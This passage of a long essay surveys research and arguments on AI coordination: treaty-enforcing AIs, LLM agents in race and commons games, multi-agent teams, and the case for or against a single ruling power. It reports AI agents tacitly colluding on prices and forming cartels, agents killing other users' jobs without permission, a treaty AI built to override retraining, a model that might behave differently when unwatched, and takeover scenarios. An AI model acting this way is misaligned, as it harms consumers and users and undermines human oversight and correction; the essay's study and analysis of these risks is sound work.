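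Forethought thinks confidential monitoring is difficult because it must be very reliable. It suggests starting with financial audits, legal disputes and supply chains, and studying how two parties could confirm what code is running on a computer in the same room. The AI employees who signed the July 2026 letter evidently thought the existing tools weren't enough. Even people who want a treaty against superintelligence expect to introduce it in stages and admit that verification might leak sensitive information.

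### A treaty with its own AI

Inspectors can report a breach, but somebody still has to respond. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the United States and China give that job to Consensus-1, an AI they design together. Its main purpose is to enforce their treaty, "taking precedence over any future orders or retraining attempts". They build it on chips that reveal tampering, so that neither country can secretly make the AI loyal to its own side.

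Consensus-1 is a commitment device because neither government can order it to ignore violations. But this makes mistakes hard to fix. If the treaty contained a bad rule, or the AI misread a good one, the two governments might be unable to correct the mistake even if they both wanted to. A more modest design would use chips that stopped working unless both governments renewed their permission every month. That would leave people in charge, although either government could then shut down the other's AI by refusing to renew.

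The two countries could use a hash to confirm that they were running the same version of Consensus-1, much as Tennenholtz's programs compare their texts. But Tennenholtz's players can understand the one-line rule they submit, while no one could read a superintelligent neural network that way. So both countries might install identical copies of a system that secretly favored one of them.

Before accepting a treaty, a country would need to be very sure that the enforcer wasn't loyal to its rival. Suppose a faithful enforcer is worth 3 to the country, having no treaty is worth 2, and permanent rule by an enforcer loyal to its rival is worth −100. The country should then accept the treaty only if it is more than 99 percent sure that the enforcer is faithful. It might become that sure of a program that only counts chips, but it would have much more trouble with an AI that could outthink its inspectors.

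Each government would probably ask its own AI to examine the design. In a variant of the scenario, both governments follow their AIs' advice to build Consensus-1, and it serves both countries well. But in the more hopeful of the two original endings, the American AI is aligned and China's isn't, so the Chinese leaders have to rely on an AI that is already working against them to judge a system they can't fully inspect.

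## Whether AI agents cooperate better than people

People could also avoid some coordination failures by letting AI agents make the decisions. An agent doesn't get tired or angry, its owner can tell it to consider everyone's interests, and two copies of the same model may be able to predict each other's choices by assuming they reason alike. Researchers have tested this by having language models play games in which people often fail to cooperate. The results vary greatly with the model and its instructions.

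### The race game with AI players

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI models on a race game that people had also played, in which rival companies choose between Safe and Unsafe development. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73 and 83 percent for the three Gemini models.

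A low rate is not always a sign of good coordination, because both players do better by racing when the maximum risk of a setback is only 10 percent, though not when it is 60 or 90 percent. A sensible pair would therefore race at the lowest risk and hold back at the others. Opus 5 came close to this, choosing Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. The Gemini models also became more careful as the risk rose, but the two small OpenAI models showed no such pattern:

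| Player | Unsafe at 10% risk | At 60% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People (after round 1) | 64% | 56% | 56% |

People had tended to copy their rivals. To see whether the models did too, Pham and colleagues predicted each player's next choice from five facts about the race. The rival's last move carried 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and 51 percent for Sonnet 5, but only 4 percent for GPT-5-nano. Opus 5's figure of 43 percent is misleading because its two copies made nearly the same choices at a given risk level, so the rival's move mostly reflected that level. A player that ignores its rival can't be provoked into racing, but it also won't be deterred by the threat to race that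 the fish farmers' pact depends on.

The researchers also ran races with three, four and five companies, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. These figures don't isolate the effect of extra rivals, because the payoffs changed too. When every company chooses Safe, each earns 1 point per round in a two-company race but loses 0.2 points in a five-company race.

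Prompts had a much larger effect. When one sentence in the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, models chose Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often. So we can't infer much from a model's behavior in this game about what it would do for a reckless employer.

It isn't clear how well the models understood the game either. Pham and colleagues tested an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22 percent of the time. Pham and colleagues didn't report the same test for the seven models in the main comparison.

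### Standard games in realistic stories

A model may have read thousands of discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, so it might recognize the game and give the textbook answer. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, tried to make this less likely by hiding the games in stories. They started with 1,612 entries from a catalog of AI risks kept at MIT. GPT-5.1 picked out 604 in which several parties' choices affected one another, matched them to six standard games and wrote a story for each match. After it removed unrealistic or muddled stories, 1,535 were left.

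In one story, a defense minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival state faces the same choice. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit the weapons, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment.

Fifteen models each played both sides of every story, and they reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 61 percent of the time. The average was 47 percent in prisoner's dilemmas and 57 percent in stag hunts. It was 77 percent in Chicken, where each side wants the other to back down but the worst outcome comes if neither does. Some models did much better than others:

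| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | All six games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% | 46% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 35% |

Gemini 3 Flash behaved roughly as game theory recommends, cooperating when it could expect to gain and defecting otherwise. Opus 4.5 cooperated even more in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt, which benefits everyone if the other side cooperates as much. But when different models played each other, scores averaged 6 points lower, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss.

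The stories mattered a great deal. When Cobben and colleagues added the numerical payoffs to them, models reached the best joint outcome 10.6 percentage points less often. When they removed the stories and left only the payoffs, models defected in about 91 percent of prisoner's dilemmas. This suggests that many models recognize the textbook game when it is presented plainly enough. An agent might therefore bargain more selfishly if its owner stated what each outcome was worth.

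The models could also have behaved well because they suspected they were being tested. Another model checked their written reasoning and found signs of this in only 0.34 percent of cases, but it couldn't detect suspicions they didn't write down.

Cobben and colleagues then tried several remedies on six of the models. A trusted mediator that privately recommended a move to each side raised the share of best outcomes by 31 points, from 62 percent. Binding contracts raised it by only 3 points. In Chicken, contracts increased crashes from 6 percent to 38 percent, because a model told that the other side would swerve often drove straight on. Letting the players exchange messages increased crashes to 26 percent. All these remedies were passages added to the stories, so the experiment shows that models will follow a mediator they are told to trust, but not that rivals could agree on one.

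No people played these games, but *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with people from an earlier experiment. Over 100 rounds, the models generally cooperated more than the people had, especially when their opponents kept changing. But a model's tendency to cooperate may vary between experiments. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Yet GPT-5 Nano was the most careful of the seven models in the race game, and it reached the cooperative outcome in 49 percent of Cobben's prisoner's dilemmas.

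### Fishing communities made of agents

Shared resources are a harder test, since agents have to restrain themselves month after month. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons, so the group can take 50 tons a month forever. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses. Two other scenarios, a shared pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

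Most 2024 models ruined the resource, often in the first month. The best model, GPT-4o, made it last a full year in 53 percent of runs. That share fell to 33 percent when a greedy newcomer joined a group of GPT-4o agents. Agents did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

Newer models still have trouble. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a version of the fishery where an agent starves if it gets less than 7 tons in a month and has no savings. The group needs 35 tons a month and can safely take 50. Even so, the fishery lasted twelve rounds in only 72.5 percent of runs, and every agent survived in only 52.5 percent. These figures are averages across the eight models, some of them small, so the most capable models of late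 2026 might do better.

Rehm also let the agents write laws as short computer programs, vote on them and live under the ones that passed. The share of runs in which nobody starved rose to 75 percent, as Ostrom's work on self-governing communities would suggest. However, the increase is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons (p = 0.21). *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) describes a similar simulation in which groups did best when they elected the policy they would follow.

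Laws hardly helped when the lake could no longer feed all five agents. The agents often proposed expelling a member to save the rest, then voted the proposal down. Rehm had the models vote repeatedly on one such law. They approved it 8 percent of the time when the ballot named who would be expelled immediately, and 55 percent of the time when the expulsion would happen in some future crisis. Starting with a reserve of food worked better, because the agents shared it and seldom proposed expelling anyone.

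### One agent for each person

In these simulations, each agent acts for itself. In practice, people will more often have their own agent, which deals with other people's agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares this arrangement with a single coordinator that serves everyone. It tests five models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol and Qwen3.8-max, on 77 scenarios in four settings.

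In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight budget for AI computation that is too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers need their repairs merged into a product before a deadline. The third is a fully booked clinic, where fitting in an urgent patient means moving a routine appointment. These are average scores for the two Claude models, with the team's agents able to send each other messages:

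| Setting and measure | Opus 5, one coordinator | Opus 5, an agent each | Sonnet 5, one coordinator | Sonnet 5, an agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software deadline: share of best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time, other patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the last setting, personal assistants arrange a group meal or trip, and one user has a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. A coordinator honored the request about twice as often as a team did.

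The teams failed in different ways. With the computing budget, many agents never did anything. In groups of four, 66 percent of Sonnet 5 agents acted at some point, but in groups of sixteen only 10 percent did. The GPT and Qwen agents often killed or shrank other users' jobs without permission, on average about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 never did this. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so a team can score well even when its agents do things users would resent.

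The assistants had a problem like the two generals, who can't be sure a message has arrived. Someone had sent the special request to the agent placing the order in at least 94 percent of runs, but the agent had it in view when it ordered in only 47 to 67 percent of runs. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed attempts with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 then honored the request 73 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent in a rerun without the rule. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5's teams from 71 to 95 percent, above the coordinator's 84 percent. Much of the gap therefore came from poor procedures, which are easier to fix than conflicting interests.

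None of this shows that people would have done better, since no human groups took part. The coordinator could also see everyone's requests and decide among them without bargaining, an advantage that rivals would rarely allow.

### Teams in which safety is nobody's job

Agents can fail together even when they all have the same goal. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them. That would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, so the two requirements conflicted.

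In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a manager split it among eight programmer agents, all using the same model. When the job was to write a program that detects sepsis, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, than for the model working alone. The drop was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 for two less capable models. When the job was to build a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop, at 3 points, and the others dropped 12 to 17. Testing a model alone therefore gives little idea of how a team of its copies will behave.

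Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others when several could deal with it. Each programmer finished its own piece, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, notice that it missed sick patients and try to fix it. When the researchers controlled for these three steps, the estimated gap shrank from 24 points to 4. This is good evidence for the explanation but not proof, because a team that was more cautious for some other reason would probably also have run more tests. The explanation fit the news recommender less well.

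The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. Neither peer review among the agents nor a group chat reliably helped. A lead also helped with the shared computing budget in *Worse Together*, but not with group orders, where the problem was unread messages.

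The study treats the single agent's choice as the right one. A team that missed more patients may have been trying harder to stay within the budget, which was also part of its instructions. Few people would defend that trade-off when a missed case is fatal, but it could be reasonable when the harm is less severe.

### Loyalty to one user

An agent can also lower a group's score by doing what it should. Suppose four researchers share a computing budget and one has less urgent work than the others. The total value is highest if that researcher's agent gives up its whole share, but the researcher might reasonably object to an agent that did so without asking. People do make such sacrifices, usually under rules they have accepted or in return for something. An agent would need to know how much its user is willing to give up, and would need some assurance that the other agents would do what they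 agreed to. More cooperation between agents can also hurt outsiders. For example, sellers' agents could cooperate to raise prices.

Users would also choose their agents and how to instruct them. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who each picked one of three models and told it to be either selfish or public-spirited. The models wrote strategies for three games about shared goods and resources, and users tended to copy others who had earned more. The agents were anonymous and couldn't communicate. These are the results after many rounds of copying, on a scale from the worst possible total payoff (0%) to the best (100%):

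| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a public good | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% |

In the large groups, at least 80 percent of users ended up with selfish agents. Size matters in the public-good game because each dollar contributed is doubled and split equally among the whole group. A contributor gets back 50 cents in a group of four but only about 3 cents in a group of 64. Some small groups also happen to consist entirely of public-spirited agents, and these do well enough for other users to imitate them.

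The simulation left out reputations, contracts and penalties, and real users may stay with a brand they like or care about more than their own payoff. But the result suggests that a developer couldn't solve the problem just by offering a more cooperative model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that when agents from different organizations share a resource, one that limits its use soon loses out to others that don't, so limits have to apply to all of them.

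## The dangers of stronger coordination and of a single ruling power

A group that solves its own coordination problem can make everyone else worse off. Sellers in the same market are in a prisoner's dilemma, because they would earn more if they all kept prices high, but each can gain by undercutting the others. Customers are better off when the sellers fail to cooperate.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market in which four sellers each pay $1 to make an item. If they compete, the price settles at $1.33 and each earns 8 cents per potential customer. If all four charge $2.05, the price a monopolist would choose, each earns 20 cents. If one seller cuts its price to $1.50 while the others stay at $2.05, it earns 34 cents and each of the others earns 8. The monopoly price is 54 percent higher than the competitive price, and it raises the share of customers who buy nothing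 from 2 to 24 percent.

### AI sellers that avoid price wars

AI agents can keep prices high without anyone asking them to. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw recent prices and its own sales and wrote notes for its next turn, but it couldn't contact its rival. The researchers told each agent to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation.

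The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92. Agents told that undercutting a rival usually sells more still charged 1.69 on average. Those warned instead against hurting profitability charged more, sometimes above the monopoly price, and earned close to a monopolist's profits. Fish and colleagues repeated the version with the profitability warning in February 2026, using GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, and the two firms captured about 43 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring.

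The agents seem to have kept prices up partly because they feared retaliation. Their notes contained 239 sentences about price wars, and a text classifier labeled 221 of these as being about avoiding one. To test whether such thoughts affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations, replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars and had it choose a price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 9 percent of the gap between the competitive and monopoly levels, so fear of a price war probably explains only part of the result. The agents also tended to lower their prices after a rival did, a milder version of the fish farmers' threat to pollute forever.

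Impatience should weaken such threats, but telling the agents to prefer earlier profits barely changed the average price, from 1.689 to 1.685. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, did get competitive prices from agents instructed to be short-sighted. They used DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, and varied the sellers in several other ways:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
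|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One large model, one smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

These results suggest that collusion would often break down in real markets, where sellers differ and may be numerous. In Lee's experiment, however, four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79 percent of the extra profit available to a monopoly, and four copies of a small Gemini model captured 72 percent. DeepSeek sellers captured 24 percent. GPT-5-nano sellers captured none, but only because they charged even more than a monopolist would and lost customers. Mixing models didn't reliably lower collusion. Only the market with one seller using each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

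Lee tested only cheap models with their reasoning turned down, so better models may behave differently. Companies may also make the problem worse by improving their agents. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), agents with instructions tuned for profit colluded more steadily, even in markets they hadn't seen before.

Agents in Andon Labs' simulated businesses can talk to one another. Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined similar schemes, although it had recognized at one point that fixing prices might be illegal, and then broke 11 truces. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to collude, but *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* attributes this to fear of punishment more than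 to ethics. A model with that motive might collude if it thought nobody was watching.

Antitrust law is poorly prepared for collusion without communication because, as Lee notes, it generally requires an agreement, and these agents can raise prices without making one. Their owners may not know it is happening. There is also some evidence from real markets, though it concerns older pricing software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations, which found that where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose if both had adopted such software but not if only one had.

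Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested three remedies on DeepSeek-V3.1 in a market with two sellers. Without a remedy, prices averaged 1.73 under the more collusive instructions. A warning that regulators were monitoring the market lowered them to 1.58. A penalty that grew with the amount of overcharging lowered them to 1.51, close to the competitive price of 1.47, although the agents saw only their reduced profits and not the rule. Adding a third seller that set prices at random around the old competitive level lowered them to 1.33. Each result comes from only seven runs, and a third seller would lower prices somewhat even if the first two had never colluded. Still, the experiment suggests that changing what agents earn works better than warning them.

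### Tools for conspirators and for the public

The AI systems in these experiments colluded on their own. Forethought also worries that people could misuse tools built to help them coordinate. AI companies could use them to collude against the rest of society, criminals could use them to find partners, and a small group could use them to plot a coup. Even law-abiding people might become more selfish if automated contracts replaced arrangements that depend on a good reputation.

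Mistrust among plotters currently gives the public some protection. If each of 20 plotters has a 5 percent chance of informing the police, there is a 36 percent chance that none of them will. A confidential AI go-between might help them find reliable partners and hide their names from one another. If it lowered each plotter's chance of informing to 1 percent, the chance that none of them informs would rise to 82 percent.

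Other tools could help either side. Forethought describes software that examines constitutions, company charters and treaties for weaknesses. Drafters could use it to close loopholes, and someone planning to seize power could use it to find them. Forethought thinks such software could still do a lot of good if everyone had it. That seems right for loopholes that people can close in time, but amending a constitution may take years, while exploiting a flaw in it may take days.

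Forethought therefore wants to build only "defense-favoured" tools, chosen and designed to help people protect themselves more than they help attackers. One of its proposals would let AI inspect a public institution's records inside a secure system, compare them with its public statements, and alert human investigators to contradictions. Forethought thinks better oversight could have prevented Britain's Post Office scandal, in which a faulty computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. But the proposed system could also expose private data or make ordinary errors look like misconduct.

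Forethought makes two main arguments for working on these tools despite the dangers. The first is that people may need better coordination to get through the development of advanced AI safely and to resist cartels and coups. The second is that the tools will be so useful that somebody is almost certain to build them, perhaps with less care. The second argument resembles the AI companies' defense of racing and has the same weakness. Careful builders reduce the danger only if their tools replace worse ones or make them safer. If they merely make the technology available sooner, they may increase the danger. Forethought admits that it hasn't seen a convincing analysis of which tools are best.

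Making agreements public could help distinguish harmful ones from useful ones. A pact among AI companies to slow down would limit what they produce, as a cartel does, and critics already suspect the companies of wanting rules that protect them from competitors. But a safety pact works better when everyone knows about it, because rivals and governments can then help check compliance, whereas a price-fixing ring has to stay secret. Tools could keep the negotiations and the companies' technical secrets confidential while requiring the companies to publish the final terms.

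### The case for one ruling power

Alexander's remedy for coordination failures is much more drastic than any of these tools. In ordinary politics, he sees a hard trade-off between discoordination and tyranny, but he doesn't say how much of one people should accept to avoid the other.

When Alexander turns to superintelligence, he stops balancing the two and calls for a Gardener. In an essay from his series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith concludes that Alexander has picked a side and is willing to take a substantial risk of tyranny.

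Bostrom's case for a singleton is more qualified. His term covers a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship as well as a superintelligent machine. Any of them could end arms races and stop ruthless competitors from displacing those who hold on to their values. In later work on the "vulnerable world", he compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. People may someday draw a black ball, a technology that destroys civilization unless they change how the world is governed. Nuclear bombs would have been a black ball if anyone could make one at home.

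As Carlsmith summarizes it, the world is exposed to this danger because governments can't reliably prevent people from breaking the law, countries can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and a few people would be willing to kill everyone. Removing the danger might take mass surveillance and a much stronger global authority. Bostrom recognizes that a despot could use the same powers. Nobody could remove a bad singleton, since a singleton can by definition prevent any challenge to itself.

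Whether a singleton is safer than many independent powers depends partly on how long the danger lasts. Suppose a world of many powers has a 0.2 percent chance of destroying itself each year. A singleton installed today would end that danger, but has a 30 percent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. The many powers are safer over one century, with an 18 percent chance of disaster, but much more dangerous over a thousand years, with an 86 percent chance. Now suppose that a century of research and debate could cut the risk of tyranny to 5 percent. Waiting would then give a 78 percent chance of getting a good singleton, compared with 70 percent for installing one immediately. Someone who accepts Bostrom's long-run case for a singleton can therefore still oppose creating one soon.

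Alexander would probably answer that there isn't a century to spare, because the first superintelligence may take over whether or not anyone is ready. But developers who believe this have a strong reason to race. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams take the greatest risks when they consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, and permanent rule by a rival's machine could easily seem that bad. The hope of installing a good Gardener could therefore make a bad one more likely.

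### Rulers and their supporters

A king still has to compete with the generals and officials who could replace him, contrary to the old argument for monarchy that a king has nothing left to compete for. *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011), by two political scientists, argues that all rulers survive by satisfying the people who keep them in power, and that the main difference between dictators and elected leaders is that dictators need fewer supporters.

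The number of people a leader depends on affects how they rule. A dictator with $1 billion to spend who depends on 100 generals and officials can give each of them $10 million. A leader with the same budget who depends on 10 million voters could give each only $100, so building roads and schools is a better way to win support. On this view, a person given more power still faces competition, and that competition can become worse for everyone outside the ruling circle.

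A superintelligence might not need any generals. It could run the factories, police and armies with copies of itself, which wouldn't demand bribes if they all had exactly the same goals. The objection would still apply while it was gaining power, because it would need people to supply chips and electricity, and could apply again if the copies' goals later changed. Alexander wants a Gardener for the whole universe, but a signal takes about 100,000 years just to cross our galaxy. Distant copies would have to act unsupervised for very long periods, and if some valued their own expansion slightly more, they could restart the competition. To prevent this, the copies would have to stay faithful the whole time, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

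A machine that could rule without supporters would not face the incentives that corrupt kings, but it would also have no soldiers or officials who could stop it by refusing orders, as they sometimes stop kings. The outcome would then depend on whether its builders had given it the right values, and they would have no way to correct a mistake. They would also have to decide whose values to use, since people disagree about religion, freedom and what a good life is.

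### The wish for total control

Carlsmith takes the danger of misaligned AI seriously, but he is uneasy about responding to it by seeking as much control as possible. He uses the Chinese terms yang for the urge to take charge and yin for the willingness to let things be. Someone who distrusts nature, markets and other minds deeply enough may conclude that nothing is safe until they, or someone who shares their values, control everything.

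That person then begins to resemble the AI they fear. People often call a dangerous AI power-hungry because it wants to use every available resource for its own goals, but a plan to fill the galaxies with happy people also involves taking control of those galaxies. On the simplest version of this view, the only thing wrong with the AI is its values, not its desire to rule the universe. Carlsmith thinks this leaves out much of what people have learned about power. Attempts to plan whole economies or design perfect cities have often gone badly, and people who seized power for a good cause have often misused it. Societies developed individual rights and checks and balances partly in response.

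He also disputes that every intelligent agent has a strong motive to take over. An agent that gets little benefit from additional resources, or cares only about the next few years, has much less to gain from ruling the universe. And we don't know how much of a disadvantage kindness is in a competition. Alexander himself suggests near the end of his essay that kindness has some mysterious power to survive.

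One reply is that giving up control lets competition decide the future rather than leaving it open, and competition may favor the most ruthless. Carlsmith accepts much of this. He asks those who would side with whatever proves strongest whether they would still do so if the winner put people in prison camps or were a swarm of tiny machines that ate everything.

This is a good reply to anyone who would let competition run its course, but it doesn't show that a single power has to control everything. Carlsmith thinks people often argue about this from a general preference for planning or freedom, when the answer depends on the details of each danger. He thinks making bioweapons at home should be illegal and governments should be allowed to regulate nuclear weapons. If the same reasons turn out to apply to AI, he would accept similar rules for it.

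### Treaties, rival powers and minimum rules

Between Alexander's Gardener and unrestricted competition there are at least three kinds of arrangement, which deal with different problems:

| Arrangement | What it could prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty on a few dangerous activities | Races to build superintelligence or new weapons | Ordinary commercial competition, people's gradual loss of influence |
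| Several powers that check one another | Tyranny by a single power | Arms races, deals at everyone else's expense |
| Minimum global rules | Races to the bottom in areas such as tax or safety | Sacrifices that the rules don't cover |

A narrow treaty works best when few people can break it. Suppose the police or inspectors stop 99 percent of attempts. If five developers try to build a banned superintelligence, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 5 percent. If 80 people try to release a deadly germ, the chance is 55 percent. Inspection also matters. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975 but has no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union joined it while secretly running an enormous weapons program. As dangerous AI gets cheaper to build, a treaty that begins by monitoring a few data centers might eventually require monitoring almost everyone.

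Even a perfectly enforced ban on superintelligence would not stop sellers from using weaker AI to deceive customers or raise prices. It also would not stop companies and governments from replacing people with AI that the ban still allowed, which is the process *Gradual Disempowerment* describes.

Dividing power among rivals gives each a reason to expose the others' abuses. The United States does this with its branches and levels of government. Dividing power among countries or superintelligent AIs could keep any one of them from ruling everybody, as long as none gets far enough ahead to ignore the rest. But the rivals might still race, or agree to divide everything among themselves. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, three AIs avoid a war by making a deal that gives two misaligned ones most of the universe. Keppo's sellers had more trouble keeping prices high when there were five of them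 than when there were three. Adding powers might likewise make conspiracies harder, but it would also make it harder to agree on a safety treaty.

Minimum rules limit how far competition can go and otherwise leave people free. For example, in 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 percent for large multinational companies, which limits tax competition, one of Alexander's traps. Countries can still compete by offering better schools or roads, or through taxes the rule doesn't cover. But in 2025 the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from its main provisions, which shows how a powerful country can weaken a rule that applies to everyone else.

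Rules for digital minds would be harder to maintain. A mind that doubled its copies every month would have 4,096 after a year, so a limit on copying would have to stop violators almost immediately. Minimum rules could set aside land and energy for humans, but only if someone could defend that reserve against minds that wanted it.

Such an enforcer would have to be stronger than any violator. If it could always prevent a challenge, it would already be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even if it enforced only two or three rules. The same problem arises with Yudkowsky's proposal that someone use AI to stop everyone else from building AI that would destroy the world. He illustrates how much power this would take with the example of destroying all the specialized chips AI runs on, though he says he doesn't advocate it. Carlsmith asks what else anyone with that much power could do. A coalition of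 countries would enforce rules more slowly and less reliably, but its members could withdraw their money and soldiers if it began to abuse its power.
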